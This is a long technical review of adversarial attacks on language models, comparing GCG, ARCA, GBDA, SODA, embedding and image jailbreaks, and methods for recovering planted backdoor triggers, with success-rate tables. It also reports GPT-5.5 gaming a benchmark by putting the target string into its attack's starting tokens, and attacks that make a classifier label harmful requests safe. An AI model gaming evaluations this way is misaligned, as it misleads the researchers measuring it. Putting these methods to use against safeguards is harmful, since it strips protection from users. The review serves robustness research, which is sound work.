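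Carlini and colleagues stress that both attacks largely succeed at the tasks they were designed for, and they don't call either one incorrect. Guo and colleagues, for example, used GBDA to cut the accuracy of a GPT-2 news classifier from 94.8% to 6.6%. That task only required GBDA to make the classifier assign any wrong topic, while the known-solution test required it to make GPT-2 produce one particular output that the model almost never produces.

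### How good was brute force?

The 100% for brute force is easy to misread. Carlini and colleagues used only targets that brute force had already reached, so it could not have scored anything else. A fairer comparison would give brute force a fresh start. Each random sequence hits a given target with a probability of one in a million, so the probability of at least one hit in a million tries is:

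$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 1 - \frac{1}{e} \approx 0.63$$

A second brute-force search of the same size would therefore pass about 63% of the tests. A search would need about three million tries to pass 95%. The true figures may be somewhat worse, because an output that appeared once in a million samples may have turned up by luck when its real prevalence is one in five million. Choosing the rarest output for each piece of text makes such cases more likely.

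Even 63% is far above ARCA's 11.1%, but we can't compare them at equal compute because Carlini and colleagues do not report how many steps or forward passes they allowed the two attacks. By the same formula, random guessing would need about 118,000 tries to pass 11.1% of the tests and about 31,000 to pass 3.1%. ARCA's gradient-guided search was therefore more efficient than guessing only if it used fewer than about 118,000 forward passes per test.

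A full GBDA run with the settings from Guo and colleagues' classifier experiments takes roughly as much compute as 3,100 forward passes. Random guessing with that much compute would pass only about 0.3% of the tests. If Carlini and colleagues used the same settings, GBDA did about ten times better than guessing with equal compute, but it still missed nearly every solution. So even when an attack searches efficiently, its failure to find a solution can be very unreliable evidence that none exists.

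The missing budgets also make it hard to say how far the pass rates would rise with more effort. If each run of ARCA had an independent 11.1% chance of passing each test, ten runs from different starting tokens would pass about 69% of the tests. Some targets are probably much harder than others, in which case restarts would help less. But in Lucas and colleagues' experiments, restarts raised the gradient attack's success rate on the defended classifier from 63% to 91%. The 11.1% therefore describes ARCA as Carlini and colleagues ran it, and more effort could have produced a higher rate.

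None of this weakens the finding that the attacks missed solutions that existed. Anyone can confirm a solution by putting the sequence into GPT-2, however long it took to find.

### From GPT-2 to an aligned model

Carlini and colleagues write in their abstract that brute force can find adversarial inputs even when the attacks fail. The inputs it found made GPT-2, which has no alignment training, produce rare but harmless outputs, such as a closing bracket. Brute force did not make an aligned model produce harmful text. Carlini and colleagues also did not know in advance of any sequence that would make Vicuna produce one of the toxic targets.

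The test covered only GPT-2 because the brute-force search took a lot of compute. Carlini's talk slides, *Are aligned language models adversarially aligned?*, also chart pass rates for LLaMA and Vicuna, but the paper gives none for either. The argument for extending the result to aligned models is that GPT-2 is easier to attack, so an attack that fails on GPT-2 is unlikely to succeed on an aligned model. The chat experiment supports this, since both attacks did best on GPT-2 from both positions.

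The chat experiment also shows why the exact pass rates don't carry over to other settings. On GPT-2, ARCA produced the toxic target 84% of the time with its tokens after the question, so it missed at most 16% of the targets. In the known-solution test, on the same model, it missed 89%. Part of the gap may come from the number of tokens, since many of the tests allowed far fewer than 30. But Carlini and colleagues also chose texts after which GPT-2 almost always writes the same thing. This makes the target unusually hard to reach, so Zimmermann and colleagues' warning about tests that are too hard applies here.

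It is hard to tell whether the tests were too hard for judging the attacks on Vicuna, because nobody had measured how often a random sequence makes Vicuna write a toxic target. If one in a thousand did, attacking Vicuna would probably be easier than the tests, and a failure would be stronger evidence of robustness than the pass rates suggest. If only one in a trillion did, attacking Vicuna would probably be harder, and a failure would be even weaker evidence than the pass rates suggest. Random sampling could hardly measure a rate that low, since a million tries would almost never find such a sequence.

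The result is therefore stronger evidence about the attacks than about aligned models. ARCA's 8% success rate on Vicuna indicates robustness only if ARCA usually finds a sequence when one exists, and the known-solution test gives good reason to reject that assumption. Vicuna might still have been robust to most of the targets, even if the attacks were also weak. Carlini and colleagues could only conjecture that a better text attack would succeed, based partly on their attacks through images, which had worked every time. They asked that future text attacks at least pass their tests before anyone treats those attacks as reliable.

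## Do newer attacks pass tests with a known solution?

In July 2023, a month after Carlini and colleagues showed how often text attacks miss sequences that exist, Zou and colleagues introduced GCG, an attack with much higher success rates than earlier ones. They chose 100 potentially harmful strings, and GCG made Vicuna write 88 of them exactly. *AutoPrompt* succeeded on 25%, and GBDA and PEZ on none. A looser test counted any answer that carried out a harmful request, and GCG succeeded on 99 requests out of 100. Sequences it found on open models also worked on closed ones, with success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% on Google's PaLM-2 and 2.1% on Claude.

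Nobody knew in advance whether the 100 strings had solutions, but each success proved that one existed. Since GCG found sequences for 88 strings, AutoPrompt must have missed at least 63 strings that had a solution, and GBDA and PEZ must have missed at least 88. A stronger attack can therefore show how weak an older one was, but we can't tell from GCG's results whether the 12 strings it failed to produce had no solution or had one that it missed.

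Zou and colleagues' comparison left out ARCA, and it used different targets from the chat experiment in which ARCA succeeded 8% of the time on Vicuna. We also can't tell from it what share of the GPT-2 tests GCG would have passed. Later tests with a known solution use different problems, so we can't directly compare their scores with ARCA's 11.1%.

### Forcing random strings

*Claudini* (2026) comes closest to a rerun, because it tested ARCA, GBDA and about 30 other published attacks on the same task with the same amount of compute. Each target was a string of ten tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary. The attack could choose 15 tokens, which were the only user text the model received. A random string has no meaning to exploit, so the test mostly measures how well an attack searches.

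A solution is guaranteed because chat models can normally repeat text on request. Ten of the 15 positions can hold the target, and the other five can hold an instruction to repeat it. Brute force could not have provided this guarantee, because the vocabulary of Qwen-2.5-7B, one of the models in the test, allows about 10⁵² ten-token strings.

*Claudini* reports average losses instead of pass rates. It defines the loss as a sum over the target tokens, but its description of the winning algorithms uses the mean, and the reported values make sense only as means. On Qwen, ARCA scored 12.26 and GBDA scored 11.17. If these were sums over ten tokens, the model would have given each target token a probability of about 30% even under ARCA, which is implausibly high for attacks near the bottom of the ranking. As means, they imply that both attacks achieved almost nothing, because a model that spread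 its probability evenly over Qwen's roughly 152,000 tokens would have a loss of about 11.9 on every target token.

The strongest earlier method on Qwen was a variant of GCG that weakens the part of the gradient passing through the network's normalisation layers. Its mean loss was 4.02 on strings held back from development, or a typical probability of 1.8% per target token. A standard program for tuning an algorithm's settings lowered the loss to 2.45 (8.6% per token), and an attack designed by an AI agent reached 0.26 (77%).

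The agent was Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model. It read the code and results of the existing attacks, wrote a new one, tested it and repeated this about 100 times. Its best attack combined the gradient change described above with ADC, a continuous relaxation from 2024. Like GBDA, ADC optimises mixtures of tokens, but it runs several mixtures in parallel and gradually restricts each to fewer tokens. ADC alone had a loss of 8.62 on Qwen, so neither component alone came close to the combination's loss. The agent mostly recombined published ideas and adjusted their settings. Its best loss during development was 0.12 when it started with the whole library of attacks and 2.12 when it started with only GCG.

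*Claudini* also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the same role. Within eight attempts, GPT-5.5 wrote an attack that put the target string into the starting tokens. This attack reached a held-out loss of 0.04, or a probability of about 96% per token. The researchers excluded it because it beat the benchmark without searching any better, and they told GPT-5.5 not to use the idea again. The model's best attack after that had a loss of 2.10.

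The shortcut confirms that very good solutions exist for these targets on Qwen, even though it isn't a better search algorithm. The published attacks missed these solutions and found nothing nearly as good as a sequence that contains the target. Each attack had a budget of 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations, enough for roughly 290,000 forward passes over 25 tokens in a model with seven billion parameters. That is slightly more than a standard GCG run uses.

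A mean loss of 0.26 is also not quite a pass, because it gives a whole ten-token string a typical probability of only about 7%. A total loss below 0.69, or a mean below 0.069, guarantees that a model choosing the most probable token at each step will write the string. A string with a higher loss may still appear, because each target token only has to be more probable than its competitors. Losses also varied between strings, so the agent's attack may have solved many strings completely and done badly on a few.

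The results on other models are less impressive. The table shows mean losses per token on held-out strings. The Qwen figures come from a second comparison in *Claudini* and differ from the ones above by a few hundredths.

| Attack | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-7B | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search (PRS) | 12.03 | 9.82 | 17.45 | 12.74 | 9.62 |
| GBDA | 11.17 | 12.15 | 13.36 | 7.08 | 11.31 |
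| ARCA | 12.26 | 9.51 | 3.75 | 1.28 | 8.72 |
| GCG | 7.62 | 4.15 | 5.04 | 1.78 | 3.55 |
| GCG after tuning | 5.32 | 3.05 | 3.55 | 1.68 | 2.72 |
| Best earlier variant of GCG | 4.05 | 3.41 | 4.38 | 2.15 | 2.15 |
| Agent-designed attack | 0.27 | 4.49 | 2.33 | 1.41 | 0.77 |

On Llama-2-7B, the agent's attack did worse than ordinary GCG, although 44 of the agent's 100 experiments used that model. Tuned GCG did best, giving each target token a typical probability of about 5%. Every method therefore fell far short of the solution that should exist on Llama-2 too. The evidence that this solution exists is weaker than for Qwen, because *Claudini* reports the shortcut's loss only for Qwen, and Llama-2 may be worse at repeating random tokens.

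The ranking of the attacks also changes from model to model. ARCA did better than GCG on both Gemma models, though its results on Gemma-7B varied widely between targets. On Gemma-2-2B, unmodified ADC reached 0.27, far better than the agent's attack. An attack calibrated on one model may therefore miss solutions at a different rate on another.

All four gradient-free attacks did worse than GCG on all five models, which suggests that gradients help considerably on this task. However, *Claudini* removed any parts of the attacks specific to jailbreaking, such as extra weight on the first target token. PRS, for example, originally used a hand-written prompt and a favourable starting sequence. A poor score here therefore doesn't mean an attack was bad at its original task.

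*Claudini* also tested agent-designed attacks on two models built or trained for security. One of them, Meta-SecAlign-70B, is trained to ignore instructions hidden in documents it processes. The attack added 20 tokens to a document to try to make the model print one harmless word instead of doing what the user had asked. After tuning, the best earlier method succeeded on 41 of 50 tasks (82%). The agent's attack succeeded on all 50, so the nine tasks that the earlier method missed also had solutions. The agent had developed this attack on random strings and unrelated models, so its better search carried over to a realistic task. On the smaller 8B version, the same agent's best attack reached 84%.

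The other model, GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, labels messages as safe or unsafe. Here the attack added 30 tokens to a harmful request to get it labeled safe. An agent that developed attacks directly on this model succeeded on 80% of 40 new requests, compared with 48% for the best published attack. The published attack therefore missed existing solutions for at least 13 requests. The eight requests on which the agent's attack failed may or may not have solutions.

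In both experiments, the attack's tokens went directly to the model, so some sequences might change when retokenized. This doesn't affect whether they exist.

### Recovering the exact prompt

To guarantee that a solution exists, Skapars and colleagues run a model on a random token sequence, then test whether an attack can find that sequence given the model's output and the number of tokens. Most of their tests use TinyStories-33M, a very small model trained on children's stories, with 1,000 random inputs of each length from one to ten tokens.

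Their own attack, SODA (sparse one-hot discrete Adam), is like GBDA in that it stores a score for every token at every position and gives the model mixtures of tokens. After each step it shrinks all the scores by 10%, which makes it easier to switch to different tokens. Every 50 steps it clears the optimiser's memory of past gradients, and every 1,500 steps it starts again from random scores. It also checks at each step whether the highest-scoring tokens solve the problem.

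In one version of the test, the attack receives the model's logits for a single output token. Logits are the scores that the softmax turns into probabilities, and TinyStories produces 50,257 of them, one for each token in its vocabulary. In the other version, the attack receives only 25 tokens of output text. Skapars and colleagues gave GCG and ARCA about as much running time as SODA. The table shows how often each attack recovered the whole input.

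| Attack | With the logits of one token | From 25 tokens of text |
|---|---|---|
| SODA | 79.5% | 3.6% |
| PEZ | 14.1% | 0.9% |
| GCG | 11.8% | 1.7% |
| ARCA | 10.1% | 1.6% |

The best earlier method with logits, which also optimises embeddings, recovered 19.7% of the inputs. Skapars and colleagues then removed parts of SODA to see where its advantage came from. Removing only the shrinking of scores lowered the success rate from 79.5% to 20.0%, and removing only the resets lowered it to 44.2%. SODA also leaves out a standard correction that Adam makes in its first steps, and restoring it lowered the rate to 45.5%. With all three changes undone, SODA recovered 23.4% of the inputs, about the same as a plain search over embeddings (24.6%). Using mixtures of tokens therefore did not improve the search by itself. The gains came from easily overlooked details of the optimiser, which is another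 reason not to judge a whole family of attacks by one implementation.

Longer inputs were much harder to recover, even with logits:

| Model | 3 tokens | 5 tokens | 7 tokens | 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-33M | 100% | 98.5% | 86.7% | 13.6% |
| GPT-2, 85 million parameters | 99.3% | 93.7% | 29.4% | 0.2% |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters | 99.7% | 92.2% | 32.9% | 0.3% |
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 93.2% | 67.4% | 11.1% | 0.0% |
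| Qwen-2.5, 3 billion parameters | 93.8% | 42.4% | 2.9% | 0.0% |

The decline is slow compared with the growth of the search space, which on TinyStories becomes 50,257 times larger with each extra token. For two-token inputs, 100,000 random guesses would cover 0.004% of the possibilities, while SODA always found the answer in under 1,000 steps. But with ten-token inputs, it almost never found the answer on any model except TinyStories.

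The effect of model size is less clear. The two versions of GPT-2 were about equally hard to attack, although one has nearly 18 times as many parameters. The larger Qwen model was harder than the smaller one at four or more tokens. Both Qwen models were harder than GPT-2, perhaps because their vocabulary is three times as large, but the two families also differ in other ways.

Ordinary text was easier to recover than the random inputs in these tests. SODA recovered 87.6% of excerpts from Reddit comments and 95.7% from children's stories like those TinyStories was trained on. With 100 restarts, it recovered some sentences of up to 17 tokens. Skapars and colleagues suggest that the logits contain more information about an input when the model was trained on similar text.

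#### Any valid sequence or the original one?

A low score on this test doesn't always mean that the search failed. When the attack has access only to text, many inputs may produce the same output, and the test counts all but one of them as wrong. A text attack on an aligned model has an easier goal, because any sequence that produces the target counts as a success.

Skapars and colleagues measured this difference for inputs of up to three tokens, with at most 1,000 steps of search. When SODA had to match a single token of output text, it found the original input in only 0.7% of tests. But 98.2% of the matching inputs it found were not the original. These figures imply that it found a matching input in roughly 39% of tests. With complete logits, every matching input was the original.

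The difference between recovering the original input and finding any valid input almost disappears for longer outputs. With 25 tokens of text, SODA recovered the original in 14.8% of tests, and only 15% of the matching inputs it found differed from the original. It therefore found a valid input in about 17% of tests. Every test had a solution of at most three tokens, so SODA failed to find any valid input in more than four out of five tests. A longer search might do better, since the main comparison allowed up to 100,000 steps.

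The logits rule out other inputs and show how close the attack is even when the model's most probable token hasn't changed. An attacker who wants a particular harmful sentence from an aligned model doesn't have the logits that a successful prompt would produce. SODA's 79.5% is therefore a poor guide to how often it would succeed in that situation, and its results from text are more relevant.

Known success rates also make it possible to interpret a failure, which is uninformative when the attack's miss rate is unknown. When SODA has the logits, it finds about 90% of random four-token inputs within 1,000 steps. Skapars and colleagues conclude that if it fails, one can be 90% confident that no four-token input produced the output. This is slightly too strong, because the confidence also depends on how likely such an input was beforehand. If the probability was 50%, a failure reduces it to about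 9%, but if it was 90%, a failure reduces it only to about 47%.

### Planted triggers

A planted trigger is a secret phrase that someone has trained a model to answer with a specific behaviour. The phrase guarantees that a solution exists, even for harmful outputs, so it can provide the kind of test that Carlini and colleagues lacked for Vicuna's toxic targets. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes the Trojan Detection Challenge of 2023, a public competition built on this idea.

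The organisers trained Pythia, an open-weight language model, to respond to 1,000 planted triggers, ten for each of 100 target strings. The targets included insults and damaging computer commands. Entrants received all the targets and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find triggers for the other 80.

The competition gave entrants two scores from 0 to 1. The forcing score measured how closely the model's output matched the target when the model was given an entrant's sequence. Recall measured how closely the entrant's sequences matched the planted triggers. Both scores were based on overlapping runs of words, so even an unrelated guess could score above 0 on recall.

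| Method | Forcing score | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 0.052 | 0.105 |
| GBDA | 0.056 | 0.116 |
| GCG, public code | 0.068 | 0.109 |
| ARCA | 0.358 | 0.077 |
| GCG, winning team | 0.987 | 0.167 |

The challenge is a known-solution test, and the best attacks passed it on the forcing score. Most entrants came close to 100%, and even simple evolutionary searches without gradients could do so. GCG's public code failed almost completely on the same problem, but the winning team's changes to GCG brought it to near-perfect success. A researcher who had run only the public code might have concluded that the targets were very hard to produce.

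These targets may have been easier to elicit than an ordinary harmful output, because the organisers had trained the model to write them. Entrants also had a list of planted triggers to start from, which an evaluator testing an ordinary aligned model would not have. One team found that a search went much faster if it started from a planted trigger for a different target, even when the two triggers and targets had nothing obvious in common.

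Recall was no better than chance. Maloyan, Verma and colleagues estimate that random sentences resembling the training triggers would score between 0.14 and 0.17, because some words would match by accident. Maloyan's doctoral thesis, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), reports about 0.17 for the attacks and 0.14 for the baseline. Entrants had found sequences that produced the targets almost every time, but these were mostly not the phrases the organisers had planted.

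The enormous number of possible triggers, which Maloyan gives as the reason for the gap, can't fully explain it, because the entrants searched the same kind of space successfully when any working sequence counted. Maloyan and colleagues had also reported that a search started at a planted trigger often moved to a nearby sequence that produced the target with even higher probability. The organisers tried to fix this problem for the final round, but only partly succeeded. A search that follows the loss will leave such a trigger, so a better optimiser would not necessarily improve recall.

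SODA recovered six planted triggers exactly from one of the competition's models, each in under 1,000 steps. But it was given the logits the model produced in response to each trigger. An investigator could have these logits if someone had used the trigger and the provider had saved them. Entrants had only the target strings, so SODA's success doesn't show it would have solved their problem.

### Trigger recovery in 2026

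Recovering the original trigger matters to an auditor who suspects that someone has tampered with a model. The TrojAI programme, run by a US intelligence research agency, spent several years on this problem. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes working backwards to a trigger as arguably the most successful detection method in the programme's competitions. But Reese and colleagues call the problem unsolved for large language models, partly because there are so many possible text inputs.

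*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested trigger recovery on about 800 models with planted behaviours. It assumed that the auditor has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has neither the training data nor an untouched copy of the model. Three gradient-based searches, including GCG, never recovered a planted trigger. Instead, they found sequences that made the model misbehave for other reasons.

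GCG was unlikely to find the planted trigger in this experiment. It searched for five tokens that would make the model begin its answer with "Sure, here is", and many sequences can do that. It also ran for at most 300 steps with 256 candidates each, less than a third of the forward passes in a standard run. Its failure shows that this kind of search doesn't identify a planted trigger, although GCG did find other sequences that worked.

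A simpler method did better. Hughes and colleagues tested each token in a list of about 24,000 random tokens on about 150 prompts, then ranked the tokens by how often they produced the unwanted behaviour. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17. But the researchers had added the trigger to the list. A random list of that size from a 150,000-token vocabulary would include any particular token only 16% of the time. An auditor could test the whole vocabulary with about six times as much compute, but there are more than 22 billion possible two-token triggers.

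The ranking also fails when a model is too easy to attack. In one version of Qwen3-4B, trained to label messages as safe or unsafe, 97% of random tokens changed the label, so the trigger's first-place rank meant almost nothing. In another Qwen3-4B model, the trigger ranked 345th because so many other tokens worked better. The original sequence was hard to find in these models because so many others were valid. Hughes and colleagues could remove many of the false candidates by measuring how strongly each token affected the link between the model's weights and its refusals.

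*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) compares a suspect model's weights with those of the model it came from, instead of searching for inputs. The method calculates how strongly the weight changes act on each token in the vocabulary, then looks for a token that stands out compared with several harmless fine-tuned models. In tests on two small models, the top-ranked token belonged to the planted trigger in all 14 ordinary cases. Khilar also cites an earlier method that runs the suspect model and detected 36 of 41 models with planted behaviours.

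Reading the weights requires a trusted original model and at least five harmless fine-tuned versions of it. Khilar built several attackers who tried to hide the trigger, and the method withstood most of them. It still found a trigger token in 12 of 14 cases when the attacker left the early layers unchanged during training, and in 10 of 12 when the attacker then retrained those layers on harmless data. Two attackers defeated it. One left more layers unchanged during training, including all those the method normally reads, then filled them with misleading changes, and recovery fell to 0 of 16. The other added a training penalty for the evidence the method looks for, and recovery fell from 2 of 2 to 0 at every penalty strength tested. The planted behaviour still worked every time in these models. The trigger remained the top-ranked token in at least one part of each network, but it no longer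 ranked first when Khilar combined results from all the parts.

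## Why do attacks on embeddings and images succeed where text attacks fail?

Text attacks have improved since 2023, but even good ones miss sequences that exist. Attacks that adjust continuous inputs, such as embeddings or image pixels, succeed much more often, sometimes on the same language models and with the same kind of target. This may be because gradient descent searches a continuous space more easily than any current method searches tokens, or because continuous inputs can express things that no short text can. In the first case, a failed text attack has probably missed a sequence that works, but in the second, there may have been none to find.

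### Images that reach the model as embeddings

After their text experiments, Carlini and colleagues attacked three open models that add vision to a language model. In two of them, LLaVA and Mini GPT-4, a separate network called a vision encoder turns the image into vectors. A projection then converts these into vectors like the language model's token embeddings, called soft tokens, which the model processes along with the embeddings of the user's words. Soft tokens don't come from the embedding table, so they don't have to match any token. Every step from the pixels to the output is smooth, so the attacker can follow the gradient of the loss back to the pixels. The third model, LLaMA Adapter, feeds the visual information into the language model's internal layers, which also lets the attacker follow the gradient back to the pixels.

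The attack started from an image of random noise and ran projected gradient descent for at most 500 steps, with practically no limit on how far the pixels could change. The conversations and toxic phrases came from the same sources as in the text experiments. The attack always succeeded:

| Model | Success rate | Average distortion |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Adapter | 100% | 3.91 |
| Mini GPT-4 (instruction-tuned) | 100% | 2.51 |
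| Mini GPT-4 (trained with human feedback) | 100% | 2.71 |
| LLaVA | 100% | 0.86 |

The distortion is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, with values from 0 to 1, a distortion of 2.51 means a typical change of about 0.0065 per value, which is less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. The attack didn't need to keep the changes small, and Carlini and colleagues report their size only to show how easy the attack was. They describe LLaVA as ten times more vulnerable than the other models, but the average distortions differ by a factor of only 3 to 4.5.

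Mini GPT-4 allows the closest comparison with text attacks, because its developers added vision to Vicuna without changing Vicuna's weights. The image attack worked every time on Mini GPT-4, whereas ARCA succeeded at most 8% of the time on Vicuna. The two experiments may not have used the same version of Vicuna, however. LLaVA's developers did retrain Vicuna, which may have weakened its alignment.

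An image of that size gave the attack 150,528 values to adjust, while ARCA could choose only 30 tokens. The image attack's 100% success rate could therefore be due to smoothness, the larger number of adjustable values, or both.

### Setting the embeddings directly

*Soft Prompt Threats* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2024) adjusts the model's input embeddings directly instead of using an image. The attack adds a few embeddings after a harmful request, initially those of ordinary characters. Its target is a response that opens by agreeing to the request. At each step, it computes the gradient of the loss and moves every number in the added embeddings by 0.001 in the direction that should lower the loss. This requires white-box access to the model.

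They compared it with four text attacks on requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. A judge model classified each answer as harmful or not. The text attacks were GCG; AutoDAN, which evolves readable prompts with a genetic algorithm; PAIR, which uses one language model to rewrite prompts for another; and an adaptive attack that needs a hand-written template for each model. Two of the target models had undergone circuit breaking, a defence that works on a model's internal representations and had resisted nearly all earlier attacks.

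| Model | Best of GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR | Adaptive attack with template | Embedding attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 89.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 93.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 34.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B, circuit breaking | 23.3% | no template | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B, circuit breaking | 0.0% | no template | 100% |

The embedding attack also reached 100% success on the much larger Llama-3-70B-Instruct. It took between 1.1 and 1.4 seconds on average, compared with more than 1,300 seconds for GCG. These times presumably cover only the steps up to the first success, since the full 200 steps could hardly finish in about a second. The model began to agree after nine steps on average.

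On Llama-2, the adaptive attack succeeded on every request using real text, so adversarial sequences existed for all of them. The best of the three fully automatic attacks failed on about two thirds of the requests. That part of the gap is due to the search, although the adaptive attack's template is much longer than the 20 or so tokens GCG usually gets. For the models with circuit breaking, there is no comparable evidence that a text solution exists for every request.

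The 100% rates also somewhat overstate how well the attacks work, because Schwinn and colleagues checked the model's answer 20 times during each attack and counted a success if any answer was harmful. In an earlier version of the paper, which used a different set of requests and looked for typical refusal phrases, they also reported how often the first answer to begin with the target counted as harmful. On Llama-2, this happened 54% to 69% of the time, depending on the number of positions, compared with 89% to 100% when all 20 checks counted. On Vicuna and Mistral, it happened more than 93% of the time. When the first answer failed on Llama-2, the search had succeeded in forcing the target, but the model refused after agreeing to the request.

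One set of embeddings can also work for many requests. Schwinn and colleagues optimised a single attack on half of the HarmBench requests and tested it on the other half. It succeeded on 91.6% of these for Llama-2 and on more than 96% for both models with circuit breaking. For comparison, they fine-tuned Llama-2 on 100 harmful conversations to remove its safety training, and the success rate reached 88.8% after 50 steps. The shared embeddings reached that rate after nine steps, without using examples of harmful text or changing the model's weights.

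#### Recovering knowledge that training had removed

Schwinn and colleagues also attacked models that had undergone unlearning, which is further training meant to remove specific knowledge. One was a version of Llama-2 trained to forget Harry Potter. It answered 2 of 55 questions about the books correctly, compared with 19 for the original Llama-2. The attack only forced an opening such as "Yes, Harry's godfather is", which doesn't contain the answer, but the model then got up to 17 questions right. On TOFU, a benchmark of invented facts, the attack raised the word overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones from below 0.3 to about 0.5.

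This comparison favours the attack too. The original model had one try per question, while the attack had up to 100, and the best result also counted answers read from the network's intermediate layers. Sampling 100 answers from the unlearned model without any attack found the right answer to 27.8% of the questions, close to the attack's 30.9%. Ordinary text prompts could therefore elicit much of the knowledge.

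The Harry Potter attack became less effective with more positions. Attacks optimised for a single question succeeded 25.5% of the time with one position and 20% with 20 positions. Schwinn and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, in which the extra freedom lets the attack force the opening of the answer in ways that damage the rest. ARCA, by contrast, did better on the GPT-2 tests with more tokens.

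### How much can one position express?

*Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (Fort, 2023) explains the strength of these attacks with a counting argument. To force one particular output, an attacker has to single it out from all the outputs the model could produce, so the part of the input the attacker controls needs enough possible settings.

Pythia-70m, a model with 70 million parameters, has embeddings of 512 numbers, and Fort stored each number in 16 bits. The embedding at one position therefore has 512 × 16 = 8,192 bits, which allows 2⁸¹⁹² different settings. (Fort's paper gives 2²⁰⁴⁸, an arithmetic error.) Choosing one of the model's 50,304 possible tokens takes only log₂ 50,304 ≈ 15.6 bits. An attacker who sets an embedding thus controls about 525 times as many bits as one who chooses a token.

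Fort tested how much of this control is usable. He drew random tokens for the context and the target, adjusted the embeddings of the first few positions for 300 steps, and found the longest target that the attack could force half of the time. The length of that target, t_max, grew in proportion to the number of positions a:

$$t_{\max} = \kappa a$$

For Pythia-70m, κ is 24.2, so changing the embedding at one position could force about 24 output tokens. On a larger Pythia model, Fort also restricted the attack to a random fraction of the numbers in each embedding. The length of the output it could force shrank in proportion to that fraction, as the counting argument predicts.

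Dividing the bits the attacker controls by the bits in the target gives what Fort calls the attack resistance, χ. Here d is the number of values in an embedding, p the bits per value and V the size of the vocabulary:

$$\chi = \frac{d\,p}{\kappa \log_2 V} = \frac{512 \times 16}{24.2 \times 15.6} \approx 21.7$$

The attacker needs to control about 22 bits of input for each bit of output. This ratio, χ, stayed between 15 and 25 in five Pythia models with between 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters, but the rule is only approximate. One position controlled fewer tokens in the 2.8-billion-parameter model than in the 1.4-billion one (105 against 128), although the larger model has larger embeddings. Phi-1, a small Microsoft model, had a χ of 49.

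*Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025) measured how much text a model can reconstruct from a few optimised vectors, and found a similar pattern. The amount grew almost linearly with the number of vectors, and Llama-3.2-1B could reconstruct 7,168 tokens from 16 of them. That is 448 tokens per vector, far more than in Fort's experiments. Part of the difference may be because ordinary text is easier to predict than Fort's random tokens.

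#### Comparing the two attacks per bit

If a bit of input had the same effect in both attacks, forcing one output token would take about 22 substituted tokens. Fort tested this on Pythia-70m with a context of 40 random tokens. His search tried all 50,304 tokens in one position, kept the best one and moved to the next position. For a 50% success rate, it had to substitute 11.7 tokens to force one output token, 16.7 to force two and 33.4 to force four. Fort summarises this as about 8 input tokens per output token.

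Fort states in his introduction that the two attacks are within a factor of two of each other per bit, but his table of results supports this only for one-token targets, where the factor is 21.7 / 11.7, or about 1.9. For longer targets it is 2.6. Tokens were more efficient per bit in every case, which Fort finds plausible because the model learned in training to respond to tokens and never to arbitrary vectors.

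Both sides of this comparison are somewhat uncertain. Each number is stored in 16 bits, but many of those bits may not affect the output. If only about six mattered, the attacks would be equal on the longer targets. The token search was also weak because it made a single pass and never revised an earlier choice. A better search might need fewer than 8 tokens. In the random-string test in *Claudini*, 15 tokens could force a ten-token target on a model that follows instructions. Fort's figure for tokens therefore reflects the limits of his search as well as the limits of tokens themselves.

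#### Where counting explains the gap and where it doesn't

The counting argument is conclusive for a single token. A token has 50,304 possible values, so in a fixed context it can make a model that always picks the most probable token produce at most 50,304 of the about 10¹¹³ possible 24-token strings. No search could therefore make one token do what a single embedding did in Fort's experiment.

But text attacks also fail on targets that are much shorter than their inputs. In the chat experiment, the attacker had 30 tokens, or about 470 bits with GPT-2's vocabulary, and the longest targets were three tokens, or 47 bits. Even at Fort's rate of 8 tokens per output token, 24 or 25 tokens should often be enough for a three-token target. The comparison is rough because Fort's models had no safety training, and an aligned model might resist some targets much more than others. ARCA's failures on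 the known-solution tests are clearer evidence, because the richer inputs available to embedding and image attacks can't explain why ARCA missed token sequences that worked.

Fort also measured the effect of distance, which had seemed to be a serious obstacle for ARCA in the chat experiment. Putting random tokens between the attacked embedding and the target did not visibly weaken the attack until there were about 100 of them. With 2,000, a single embedding still controlled about 8 output tokens. Fort's models and targets differed from those in the ARCA experiment, but the result shows that an early position can strongly influence a distant output. ARCA may have failed to find tokens that use this influence, or there may have been few such tokens.

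### Images that become tokens

Some newer models convert images into discrete tokens before passing them to the language model, so they provide a natural experiment on the effect of discreteness. An image attack on such a model can still adjust pixels smoothly, but the model then converts the altered image into tokens from a fixed list.

Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024) attacked Chameleon, a family of models from Meta, in *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*. Chameleon turns an image into 1,024 vectors, then replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a learned list, called a codebook. This replacement has no useful gradient, because a small change to a vector usually doesn't change which entry is nearest.

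Rando and colleagues therefore trained a small network, called a shortcut, to imitate the replacement smoothly. One version produces an embedding directly, and the other produces a weighted mixture of tokens, as GBDA does. They used these shortcuts to optimise an image for each of 80 harmful requests, then tested the images both with the shortcut in place and with Chameleon's real tokenizer. They also ran GCG with 20 text tokens on the same requests.

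| Attack on Chameleon-7B | With the continuous shortcut | With real tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Image, shortcut to embeddings | 70.0% | 0.0% |
| Image, shortcut to mixtures | 71.3% | 47.5% |
| GCG, 20 text tokens | not applicable | 63.8% |

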